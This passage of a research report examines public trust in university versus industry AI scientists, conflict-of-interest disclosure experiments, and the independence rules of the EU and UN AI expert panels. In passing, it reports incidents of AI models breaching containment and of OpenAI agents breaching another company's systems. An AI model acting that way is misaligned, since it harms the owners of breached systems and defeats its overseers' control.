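An older survey compares employers more cleanly because it asked about both university and industry scientists. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Calice, Bao and colleagues, 2020) reports on a YouGov survey of 2,700 US adults in February and March 2020. Respondents rated how far they trusted various groups to keep society's best interest in mind in the development of AI. University scientists ranked highest, with 23.2% of respondents trusting them mostly or very much, compared with 17.8% for industry scientists, 9.5% for Facebook and 8.5% for Congress.

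The 5.4-point difference between university and industry scientists is probably too large to be sampling error, but it is small, equivalent to about one more person in 20 saying they trusted the university scientist. The difference between industry scientists and Facebook was larger, so people seem to have distinguished between a company and the scientists who work in industry. Anthropic's 15% for "AI companies" may therefore understate how much people trust a company's safety researchers.

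Politics mattered much more than this to trust in university scientists. In the same survey, 79% of Democrats trusted them at least somewhat, compared with 48% of Republicans and 38% of people who leaned Republican. Calice and colleagues found that trust in most other institutions differed little by party. University scientists' lead over industry scientists therefore probably came mostly from Democrats, and there may have been no lead among Republicans. Independence from AI companies is unlikely to reassure people who distrust universities for other reasons.

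Two years earlier, the difference between university researchers and companies was also small. In June 2018 the Center for the Governance of AI (2019), then part of the University of Oxford, surveyed 2,000 American adults. Half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI in the public's interest, about the same share as for the US military. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports that in the same survey, on a scale from 0 (no confidence) to 3 (a great deal), university researchers averaged 1.56 and technology companies 1.44.

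Zhang and colleagues compared the public with 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. The researchers had high trust in scientific and international organisations to shape AI in the public's interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and little trust in Facebook or national militaries. They understood the technology far better than the public did, and they also preferred scientific bodies to companies, though they disagreed with the public about the military. Many of them worked at universities, however, and may have been favouring institutions like their own.

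Three of the University of Wisconsin–Madison researchers who ran the 2020 survey worked on a newer one, published in June 2026. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) gives no figures comparing trust in university and company scientists, but it does report views on funding for AI research. Of the 2,519 US adults surveyed in October 2025, 52% supported industry funding and 24% opposed it, while 47% supported federal funding and 32% opposed it.

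Many Americans who would not let AI companies make the decisions therefore seem happy to let them pay for research. This is some evidence against the idea that company funding would destroy public trust in academics. But the question didn't mention universities or safety, and some respondents may have wanted companies to bear the cost instead of taxpayers.

### Why people trust AI scientists less than other scientists

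Americans rate AI scientists lower than scientists in general. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) compared views of these two groups and of climate scientists, using a nationally representative panel of US adults. Respondents rated 13 statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows average scores for six of them, with higher scores being more favourable. The scores for climate scientists date from 2023 and the others from 2025.

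| Judgement | AI scientists | Scientists in general | Climate scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Unbiased in their own area | 2.79 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Benefit me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

The public seems to doubt the honesty of AI scientists, and whose interests they serve, more than it doubts their knowledge. Compared with scientists in general, AI scientists were furthest behind on trustworthiness, by 0.59 points. They were 0.54 behind on personal benefit and 0.52 behind on both shared values and unintended consequences, but only 0.26 behind on competence. Walter and colleagues attribute the difference between the two groups mainly to the belief that AI science causes unintended consequences, the item on which AI scientists scored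 lowest. The gaps on the other items suggest a broader explanation.

That ought to favour academics, since honesty is the part of credibility that independence from companies affects. But Walter and colleagues didn't distinguish between university and company scientists, so their results have two possible explanations. If "AI scientists" made people think of company employees, academics might avoid the low ratings by making their independence known. If people were reacting to the technology itself, independence would not help much. Academic safety researchers might still gain credibility by explaining that they study the unintended consequences of AI and don't sell the products that cause them.

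AI scientists did have one advantage, in that people's views of them depended less on politics. In 2025, liberals rated them an average of 0.28 points higher than conservatives did across the 13 items. The difference was 0.85 for science in general and 1.32 for climate science. The small gap for AI scientists is surprising given the wide party gap over university scientists in 2020. One possible explanation is that conservatives object to universities more than to AI research. If so, an academic who stresses a university affiliation could gain liberal listeners but lose some conservative ones.

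Scientists in general face some suspicion too. *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* reports that 53% of Americans agreed that scientists give the public unbiased conclusions about their own area of inquiry, 22% disagreed and the rest took neither side. An academic safety researcher trusted as much as other scientists would still have to persuade a large minority.

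### Trust to advise and trust to decide

People can want a group's advice without wanting that group in charge. In the Bryson Gillette poll, university researchers ranked first as a source of safety guidance. On who should determine the development of advanced AI, the top three answers were international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations. AI companies came fourth, higher than their low standing as a source of guidance would suggest.

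Calice and colleagues found a similar reluctance to put scientists in charge. Only 22% of their respondents agreed that scientists know best what is good for the public, and 65% thought the public should have a say in how society applies scientific research and technology. Someone with these views might believe a professor's report on a dangerous model and still want elected politicians to decide what to do about it. Anthropic's 43% figure for independent experts concerns decision-making, so it may understate how many people would believe the experts' advice.

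Survey results also depend on which answers people can choose. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 US adults whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight and "none of the above". The most popular answer was "none of the above", which Sargent and colleagues interpret as having no opinion. But universities were not on the list, so anyone who trusted them most had to choose "none of the above" or a partnership that might include them.

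Similar poll questions can produce very different results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of data on AI, includes two polls from 2025 on whether Americans trust their government to regulate AI. The polling company Ipsos found that 31% trusted it to do so responsibly, and the Pew Research Center found that 44% trusted it to do so effectively. Later the same year, Anthropic found that 20% trusted the federal government to make decisions about AI. The three polls also differed in their samples, so it is impossible to say how much of the variation came from the wording.

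The answer options can also affect survey results. Half of Americans expressed confidence in university researchers in 2018, but only 23% said in 2020 that they trusted university scientists mostly or very much. Trust probably didn't halve in under two years. The 2020 survey let people answer "somewhat", and the 23% excludes those who did.

For these reasons, the Centre for the Governance of AI's *What does the public think about AI* warns that results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing. The order in which one poll ranks different advisers is therefore better evidence than any single percentage. It is hard to tell whether the public's preference for academics is growing. The gap between outside experts and companies looks much larger in Anthropic's poll than in the 2018 and 2020 surveys, but Anthropic asked a different question about different groups. *What the public thinks about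 AI and the implications for governance* (Schiff, Ahn and colleagues, 2025), a review of opinion in the United States and Britain, notes a lack of studies that follow attitudes over time. Walter and colleagues did ask the same questions about AI scientists in 2024 and 2025, and found no significant change.

### Outside the United States

The surveys of the public described so far covered only Americans, who may be unusual. In 2025, Ipsos asked people in 30 countries whether they trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, and Stanford HAI reports that an average of 54% did. The United States had the lowest figure, at 31%, Britain was near the bottom at 39%, and Singapore had the highest, at 81%.

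Pew also asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted foreign governments to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. These polls concern regulators, not scientists, so they cannot show whether a Singaporean or a German would prefer a professor to a company employee. They do suggest that where most people trust the government, a scientist at a state AI safety institute might be at least as believable as one at a university. In the United States, a link to government might make an adviser less believable.

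### What people say and what they believe

Stated trust is a poor guide to what people do. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 46% of adults used AI tools at least weekly, although AI companies scored badly as a source of guidance on safety. Using a chatbot doesn't mean believing its maker's safety report, since people may use a product they distrust for convenience or because their employer expects it. But someone who tells a pollster that AI companies are untrustworthy might still be reassured by a well-written company report, especially if no professor has published a reply.

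The polls also don't show why people prefer university researchers. Some may value their independence, while others may assume that professors know more or may just like universities. The answer option "AI researchers at universities" doesn't mention that some of these researchers take company money, hold a second job in industry or hope for one. People who chose it because they imagined advisers with no industry ties might not trust researchers who disclosed such ties.

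These polls also asked about trust in general, without specifying what the adviser says, so a respondent who would believe a whistleblower from OpenAI but not its press office could not say so. Researchers can measure belief more directly with randomised experiments in which people read the same message with different affiliations or funders attached.

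## Experiments on affiliation, funding and disclosure

Unlike a survey, a randomised experiment can isolate the effect of a stated employer or funder on a message's credibility. Researchers randomly assign which employer or funder each reader sees attached to the message, so the groups should be alike, on average, in their politics, education and knowledge of the subject. If one group then believes the message less, the label is very probably the cause.

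Most of these experiments measure only perceived credibility. In some experiments on disclosure, however, the researchers knew the right answer and could measure how far an adviser with a conflict of interest strayed from it.

### Adding a company to a research team

Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, tested how Americans react when a company joins a research project. In their first experiment, 526 people read about a planned study of whether small amounts of trans fats in food are harmful. The partners were Kellogg's, Purdue University, a government health agency and the non-profit Union of Concerned Scientists, alone or in any combination. Each person read about one of the 15 possible partnerships, chosen at random. A second experiment, with 627 people, was about the possible health benefits of genetically modified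 grain.

Participants rated the partnership's fairness from 1 to 7, including whether it would hide findings that its members disliked. They also rated whether they would use the results to choose their own diet, tell others about them and want the government to pay attention to them. The table shows average scores for four of the partnerships.

| Partners | Fairness (trans fats) | Fairness (modified grain) | Would use results (trans fats) | Would use results (modified grain) |
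|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purdue | 5.17 | 5.05 | 4.56 | 4.98 |
| Kellogg's | 3.64 | 3.95 | 3.31 | 4.47 |
| Purdue and Kellogg's | 4.23 | 4.20 | 3.92 | 4.33 |
| Purdue, Kellogg's and the non-profit | 4.82 | 4.58 | 4.23 | 4.77 |

Each of these averages comes from only 26 to 44 people, so small differences between rows mean little. Estimates that use all 15 partnerships are more reliable. Including Kellogg's in a partnership lowered perceived fairness by 0.92 points in the first experiment and 0.73 in the second. Including Purdue raised it by 0.21 and 0.18, but neither increase was statistically significant.

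Besley and colleagues conclude that the university had no consistent effect, but two positive results that both narrowly missed significance look more like a small benefit. Combined, they give a gain of about 0.19 points (95% confidence interval roughly 0.03 to 0.35). Kellogg's lowered a partnership's score by about four times as much as Purdue raised it. The non-profit helped more than the university, adding 0.41 and 0.27 points.

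If this holds for AI, professors are more credible than company scientists mainly because no company is involved, and the university's name adds little. A professor who takes on a company partner would then lose much of that advantage. This seems at odds with the 2025 poll in which 52% of Americans supported industry funding of AI research, but people may support company funding and still doubt the findings.

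In a third experiment, 222 people described the trans fats partnership in their own words. Of those whose version included Kellogg's, 77% made a negative comment, compared with 28% of the others. Many expected the company to slant the results to protect its profits, and one was reminded of the tobacco industry. About 30% thought the other partners might keep Kellogg's in check, and they seemed to trust Purdue more than the government agency or the non-profit to do so.

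Besley and colleagues chose Kellogg's partly because students in an earlier test liked it better than similar companies, so a less popular company might do more damage. But they dropped participants who could not correctly identify the partners, so their results describe people who noticed the company, and many readers of a real report would not notice it.

### Doctors and peer reviewers

In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and eight colleagues published an experiment on 269 American doctors in the New England Journal of Medicine. According to The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*, each doctor read summaries of three trials of made-up drugs. The summaries varied in how rigorous the trial was and in whether they named a large drug company, the US National Institutes of Health or nobody as the funder. The doctors recognised which trials were more rigorous.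 But among equally rigorous trials, they found the company-funded ones less credible and were less willing to act on them.

The journal's editor-in-chief objected that doctors should judge a trial by the quality of the information in the full report. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a doctor's reply in NEJM, defended their skepticism, arguing that even an eight-page article cannot record every decision behind a trial. A company may leave a negative trial unpublished, compare its drug with a weak rival or change the main outcome after seeing the data, and the trials it does publish will still look rigorous.

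The Incidental Economist agrees that discounting company-funded work is rational if such problems are more common in it, but points out that a list of scandals does not show that they are, or by how much. Readers of a company's AI safety report have the same difficulty deciding how much to discount a good result.

Other experiments on doctors have found little or no discounting of industry-funded research. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists judged a trial of an invented drug about equally reliable whether or not they were told a company had funded it, even though they were critical of the drug industry. Psychiatrists who received company money or visits from company representatives found the trial more credible than others did, but these ties were not randomly assigned, so they may not be the cause. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest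 in abstracts*, a trial with general practitioners, found no evidence that these disclosures had a large effect on their confidence in a study's conclusions.

*Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports the most realistic test, which used real submissions. The researchers worked with a leading journal of emergency medicine for almost four years, and the trial covered 1,480 papers and 838 reviewers. For each paper, some reviewers received the authors' declarations of interests and others did not, so reviews of the same paper could be compared with and without disclosure.

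The declarations made no detectable difference to reviewers' scores. On a scale from 1 to 5, reviewers who saw them gave an average of 2.74, and those who did not gave 2.70. For papers whose authors declared a conflict, the averages were 2.96 and 2.85. If anything, reviewers who knew about a conflict gave higher scores, and the confidence interval for the difference (−0.05 to 0.26) is consistent with at most a tiny penalty. Conflicts involving companies had no more effect than other kinds. Yet the reviewers said that conflicts of interest were important and that they could correct for them.

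John and colleagues give two reasons why experiments with invented summaries may exaggerate the effect of funding. Someone who reads several summaries in a row, with different funders, will almost certainly notice the funder. Doctors also know that they are supposed to distrust company money. Both reasons apply to Kesselheim's experiment, whose participants knew what the study was about and that the trials were invented.

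Another difference is that John's reviewers had the whole paper and the training to judge it. People probably rely most on who funded a study when they have little else to judge it by. If so, company ties in AI safety would matter more to a minister or a newspaper reader than to another researcher. Peer review would also do little to correct for company funding, even when authors declare it.

### Advisers who disclose a conflict

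Disclosure may also change what the adviser says. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, reported that advisers gave more biased advice when they had to disclose a conflict. Cain, in a dissertation also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the details. The experiment had 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University, and it worked as follows:

1. A student in the role of adviser examined a jar of coins closely and wrote down a suggested value for another student, the estimator.
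2. The estimator read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and guessed its value. More accurate guesses earned the estimator more money.
3. In one group, advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate. In the other two groups, they earned more when the guess was too high.
4. In one of those two groups, a note in large type under the suggestion told the estimator that the adviser's pay depended on a high guess. In the other, the estimator learned nothing about the adviser's pay.
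5. Advisers also recorded their own best estimate of the jar's value, and earned a bonus if it was accurate.

There were six jars, worth $18.16 on average. The table shows the average results per jar.

| | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's own best estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
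| Gap between guess and suggestion | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosing the conflict raised advisers' average suggestion by $4.00. Estimators moved only about $2.50 further from the advice than when the conflict was hidden, and that difference was not statistically significant. Their errors grew, a statistically significant increase. They also earned less and their advisers earned more, but both differences fell just short of significance.

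The average guess after disclosure, $18.14, was almost exactly right because students tended to undervalue the jars and the inflated advice raised their guesses. Individual guesses, however, were further off. Cain therefore also measured errors against what advisers with no conflict thought the jars were worth. By that standard, the average error was $3.41 with no conflict, $4.52 with a hidden conflict and $6.20 with a disclosed one.

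Cain ran a second experiment to avoid this problem. In it, 261 participants estimated the sale prices of four houses near the university, and each estimator kept the same adviser throughout. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with no conflict suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict $236,000 and those with a disclosed conflict $255,000. This time disclosure led estimators to discount the advice significantly. When the house-price experiment was repeated, advice was again more biased with disclosure, but the effects on estimators' guesses were weak or absent.

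*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines two mechanisms by which disclosure could make advice worse. In strategic exaggeration, advisers expect the listener to discount what they say, so they inflate it to compensate. In moral licensing, advisers feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

Listeners find it hard to ignore a number they have heard. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered factual questions after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. For the US population, then about 281 million, the suggestions were 422 million and 141 million. Some students read a warning that the suggestion came from someone who wanted their answers to be too high or too low. The suggestions strongly affected the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

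Later research found that whether disclosing a conflict of interest makes advice more biased depends on the adviser. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, argues that disclosure reminds advisers of what people in their position normally do. Disclosure tended to increase bias when ordinary participants played financial advisers, whom they expected to be selfish, and to reduce it when they played medical advisers. Among real financial and medical professionals, disclosure typically reduced bias.

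In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge experiments in which feedback, sanctions or professional norms softened the bad effects of disclosure, but argue that disclosure does best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Cain helped to run the original experiments, so this is partly a defence of his own work, but the point is fair. A professor with a company grant usually believes what they say, and the listener has to guess at a bias that the professor may not notice either.

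In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used coin jars to study advisers who had reputations to protect. They argue that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Academic safety researchers also care about their reputations, but a reputation for accuracy can keep advice accurate only if someone eventually checks the advice against the truth, which may never happen with a prediction about AI risk.

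Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. In four experiments reported in *Insinuation Anxiety*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2018) found that disclosure lowered trust in the advice but could also make people worry that rejecting it would look like an accusation. An official meeting with a professor who has just disclosed holding company shares might feel this pressure, but someone reading the professor's paper at home has nobody to offend by doubting it.

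The coin-jar result is a reason for caution about academic safety researchers' declarations of interests, but only a weak reason to expect them to backfire. The student advisers had no professional standards to uphold, and their pay rose directly with the listener's error. A researcher with a company grant has a vaguer incentive and publishes methods that others can criticise. Private advice to a minister is closer to the experiment, because it may be little more than a judgement that the minister cannot check.

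### From drugs and food to AI

The public's suspicion of company involvement probably carries over to AI. Besley and colleagues studied how ordinary people judge research on a product's safety, which is close to what people do when they hear that a chatbot is safe. The size of the effect may differ for AI, with some reasons to expect a larger effect and others a smaller one.

People tend to rely on the fairness of a process when they are unsure of the right answer, according to research that Besley and colleagues cite. AI safety has no settled method like the drug trial, so an expert's employer could matter more there than in medicine. The same research suggests that fair procedures matter little to people who see an issue as a moral one. Someone who already thinks building superhuman AI is wrong may not care who wrote a safety report.

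An AI company's name can also signal knowledge, because its staff have access to models that outsiders lack. People wouldn't expect Kellogg's to have unique access to evidence about how trans fats affect the body. An AI company's scientists might therefore lose less credibility than Kellogg's did, at least with listeners who know about that access.

These experiments also did not test whether people believe a company scientist who says that the company's own product is dangerous. Besley's partnerships had not yet produced any findings, and the experiments on doctors measured how they judge evidence about a new drug.

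A limited search found no experiment that varies whether a statement about AI risk comes from a professor, a company scientist or an executive. The closest match, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), surveyed the audience of a Harvard book talk in March 2026 before and after the event. It measured changes in how likely people thought an AI catastrophe was and how much priority they gave to preventing one. But everyone attended the same event, so the survey could not separate the speaker's effect from that of the arguments.

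An experiment that could separate them would give each participant one short statement about a new AI model. Half would read that tests had found the model safe, and half that tests had found it dangerous. The speaker would be one of the following, chosen at random:

- a professor with no company ties
- a professor whose research the model's developer funds
- a safety researcher at the developer
- an executive at the developer
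- nobody in particular

Before and after reading, participants would estimate how likely the model was to be dangerous. If they reason as Bayes' rule recommends, and see no benefit to the company in alarm, a reassurance should move them most when it comes from the independent professor, and a warning should move them most when it comes from the company's safety researcher. If they simply dislike AI companies, they will discount what the company's staff say in both cases. Comparing the two professors would show how much a grant reduces a professor's credibility. Comparisons with the unnamed speaker would show whether a professor gains credibility or a company employee only loses it.

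The experiment would need about 390 people in each of its ten groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a modest difference between two speakers, a fifth of a standard deviation. Detecting a difference of that size between the speaker's effect on warnings and on reassurances would take about 780 per group, or 7,800 in all. Anthropic's poll was several times larger than that. Researchers could also repeat John's trial at a machine-learning conference, showing some reviewers the authors' company ties and hiding them from others.

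## Who sits on official expert panels, and under what rules

A government that wants advice on AI safety has to decide whether people with company ties may give it. The European Union and the United Nations both appointed panels of AI experts in 2026 and describe them as independent, but they mean different things by the word. The EU excludes employees of AI companies, while the UN appointed several, along with many more academics.

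### The European Union's panel

The AI Act is the EU's main law on AI, and the European Commission's AI Office enforces its rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. On 1 June 2026, the Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 experts to advise the office (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Most work in academia, according to the Commission's page on the panel. The rest come from independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is a professor at the University of Cambridge.

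The panel has more power than an ordinary advisory group. A majority of members can formally alert the AI Office that a model poses a systemic risk, meaning one that could harm the EU's market or society as a whole. The member leading a task can also ask the AI Office to demand information that a company has not made public, if a third of the panel agrees. The office may refuse, and only the few members working on the task see the company's reply.

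The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that in autumn 2026 the panel contributed questions to the office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents in which the companies had lost control of models. The office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment and what the companies had changed since. An academic working alone would usually need a company's permission to learn such things, so the panel's legal powers partly make up for outsiders' lack of knowledge.

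Appointment records seldom reveal why a government chose someone, but the EU AI Act makes independence one of the criteria for its scientific panel. Under *Article 68*, every member must have expertise in AI, be independent of any provider of AI systems, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. Members may not take instructions from anyone. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires members to be independent to avoid conflicts of interest, which concerns whether their credibility is warranted. It also requires them to publish declarations to ensure trust in the panel's work, which concerns whether others see them as credible.

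The academic majority is weaker evidence that the Commission prefers professors. The law excluded company staff, and academics were probably the largest remaining group with the right expertise. The Commission also had to appoint at least one expert from each member state that had a suitable applicant. Every member state has universities, but few have a leading AI company.

Members can be independent of companies but not of one another. Three of the 60, including Ó hÉigeartaigh, work at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and two others used to. People who have worked together may share assumptions and mistakes, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers.

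### What the EU rules forbid and what they only reveal

Article 10 of the regulation says that during their two-year term, members may not be employed by an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. "Provider" covers anyone who develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, even free of charge. The ban therefore applies to far more than the few companies that make the most advanced models.

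Without the words "could affect their independence", the ban would cover anyone who pays for ChatGPT, since they have a contract with OpenAI. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) left those words out, and also applied the ban from the date of application. Under the regulation, the Commission has to judge harder cases, such as a former employee who may still be bound by a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that could well affect what that person tells the panel.

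The rules leave a larger gap for research funding. A company that sponsors university research typically signs the contract with the university, so the professor who runs the project may have no contract with the company. Article 10 seems to let a professor join the panel even if Google funds the whole laboratory, although the professor must declare the money. The table shows how the rules treat different ties.

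| Tie to an AI provider | What a panel member must do |
|---|---|
| Current job | Give it up |
| Current consultancy or other personal contract that could affect independence | Give it up |
| Job, consultancy or unpaid post in the past five years | Declare it |
| Grant, fellowship or free resources for the member's research institution in the past five years | Declare it |
| Current investment of more than €10,000 in one company, or at least 5% of its votes | Declare it |
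| Smaller investment, or a job that ended more than five years ago | Declare it only if it could seem to undermine independence |
| Hope of a future job | Declare it only if it could seem to undermine independence |

The investment threshold applies to each company separately, so a member with €9,000 in each of five AI companies could answer "no" to the question about investments despite having €45,000 invested in the industry. A member with a million euros in one company would have to answer "yes", but Article 10 would not automatically exclude them.

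The form also covers interests unrelated to companies. Applicants must declare research support from governments and non-profits with an interest in AI, patents that the panel's work might affect, and relevant interests of their spouses, parents and children. They must also say whether they have held a position in which they defended an opinion on the subject. This question partly covers professors whose reputations rest on their views about AI risk.

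An applicant who declares an interest may still join. Commission staff decide whether the interest amounts to a conflict, and if it does, they can reject the applicant or impose limits, such as excluding the member from certain meetings, from drafting an opinion, or from a vote. Such recusals suit a panel that sometimes deals with one company's model and sometimes with the whole industry. AI Office staff also check applicants' declarations against public information, such as their publications, and the Commission can dismiss a member who breaks the rules.

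The Commission publishes the members' declarations but takes technical measures to keep them out of search results, so someone who searches for a member's name will probably not find them. The form has fields for the funder's name, the dates and a description, but not for the amount of money. Unless members volunteer the amount, readers cannot tell a €5,000 travel grant from €5 million for a laboratory.

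Former company staff are eligible, and the panel includes Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI. Former employees know how a company makes decisions, which few professors do. They might also own shares in the company or feel loyalty or resentment toward it, so it is hard to predict which way their past employment would bias their advice.

The rules are weakest on future jobs. Article 10 applies only during the term, so it does not stop a member from joining an AI company the day after the term ends. Members must report changes in their interests, including upcoming activities. This should cover a job they have accepted, but few are likely to declare a job they only hope to get.

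### Whether any company tie should disqualify an expert

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, wanted a stricter rule. In a 2024 letter to the Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, it argued that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and universities to influence regulators indirectly. It thought company money was so widespread that the Commission would have to avoid conflicts of interest altogether, and it quoted David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety regulator, who wrote that a conflict of interest "cannot be managed. It must be eliminated."

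In the letter, ICCL also predicted that AI companies would challenge decisions in court on the grounds that the experts involved were not objectively impartial. Its example of a successful challenge was a case that the drug company D&A Pharma had brought against the Commission and the European Medicines Agency, which evaluates drugs for the EU. The EU's highest court ruled in that case in March 2024. If AI companies do bring similar challenges, an expert's conflict of interest could help the company that the expert had advised against, particularly if the conflict is a tie to a rival.

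Tech Policy Press' *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* argues instead that industry ties need not be a problem if a decent number of members have none and the panel is impartial as a group. It argues that the best people in AI often have some contact with industry, through research grants, policy work or contracts to test models for weaknesses.

Judging the panel's independence as a group can mislead, because the whole panel seldom works on a task. For each task, the Commission may appoint one member to lead and two to contribute. If all three had grants from the company whose model they were assessing, it would matter little that the other 57 did not. The regulation addresses this by requiring the Commission to consider conflicts of interest when it assigns each task. That seems a better safeguard than a target for the whole panel, provided that the Commission applies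 it strictly.

ICCL's rule would make such care unnecessary, but it might exclude many of the people who know most. ICCL thought the Commission would easily find enough excellent academics without conflicts, because the EU and its member states fund so many. Whether it was right depends on how many academics who understand advanced models have taken company money. Far fewer mathematicians may have done so than people who test the latest chatbots.

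ICCL suggested that experts with conflicts of interest could instead join the AI Act's Advisory Forum, a separate body in which industry, civil society and academics give the Commission their views. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the forum elected two co-chairs in November 2026, one from a Portuguese AI company to represent commercial views and one from a civil society group to represent non-commercial views. The Commission can therefore hear from companies without presenting their staff as independent.

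### The United Nations' panel

The UN General Assembly established its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel's main job is to write a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. Unlike the EU's panel, it has no part in enforcing any law. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join, according to the UN's *FAQ*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said three UN bodies reviewed the candidates (*Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*). He then recommended 40, whom the General Assembly appointed in February 2026. Their terms run until February 2029, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington.

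At the time of the vote, Euronews (2026) quoted Guterres as saying that the panel would provide "rigorous, independent scientific insight". About two thirds of the members are mainly academics, judging by the biographies on the UN's *Panel Members* page. But five of them work for large companies that develop AI:

- Joëlle Barral, who leads AI research at Google DeepMind
- Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya
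- Maximilian Nickel, a research director at Meta
- Silvio Savarese, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce and also a professor at Stanford
- Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank

At least six more have founded or run technology businesses. They include Jian Wang, who founded the cloud business of the Chinese company Alibaba, and Vukosi Marivate, a professor who co-founded Lelapa AI, the South African firm that trained a model on free Microsoft credits. So at least 11 of the 40 have a visible company tie, not counting grants or shares. The EU's rule would have excluded all five current employees.

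As with the EU's panel, an academic majority does not prove that the UN prefers academics. If two thirds of the 2,600 applicants were also academics, the UN chose academics at the same rate as everyone else. The selectors also had to consider geography, gender, academic discipline and nominations from governments, and they could pick at most two people of any one nationality.

Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, writes that protecting the panel from technology companies had wide support in the negotiations, but independence from governments caused a dispute. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say over the panel's administration and more say over its membership, and richer countries strongly opposed this. Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, so this is a participant's account. He doubts that the panel can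 escape company influence when four members have their main jobs at large US technology firms.

The UN could have separated companies from the panel more clearly. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended a separate council through which companies could give advice. It also included a proposal to let up to three experts with industry ties join each working group. Under such a plan, company staff could have shared what they knew without being full members.

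The five company employees on the UN panel are a minority, but their influence depends on how the panel makes decisions. If it votes by majority, they need 16 other members to agree with them, whereas if it works by consensus, one determined member may be able to soften the panel's wording. The employees might equally use that influence to correct mistakes about how AI companies work, which is presumably one reason to appoint them.

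The UN Scientific Panel on AI's work on OpenAI shows how complicated conflicts of interest can become. On 21 September 2026, the panel published an assessment of an incident in which OpenAI's agents breached another company's systems (*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). Google and Meta compete with OpenAI, so their employees on the panel had a possible interest in a harsh verdict. Microsoft also sells AI but has invested heavily in OpenAI, so its employee had reasons to lean either way. Under rules like the EU's, all three might have had to sit out the discussion.

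### Rules that the panel writes for itself

Members of the UN panel must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict. During the negotiations, an early UN (2025) draft of the panel's terms only encouraged candidates to disclose their conflicts. A later UN (2025) draft required them to do so, both as candidates and, if appointed, throughout their term.

*One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026), a blog post on how institutions govern overlapping roles, reports that the UN assessed the declarations before nominating anyone and, where necessary, agreed on measures such as recusal. If done well, this may have kept the panel's judgement sound. But the public cannot read the declarations, so it has to trust the UN's assessment.

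The UN General Assembly resolution that created the panel, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), settles little else. It provides for two co-chairs, only one of whom may come from a developed country, and up to three vice-chairs. Oweke explains that governments could not agree on detailed rules, so these officers have to write the panel's procedures and administer them. Panel members thus have considerable control over the rules for their own conflicts of interest.

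Independence from governments is also a concern. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert whom Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. If the worry is a government's influence, a professor at a state university with no company ties could raise it too.

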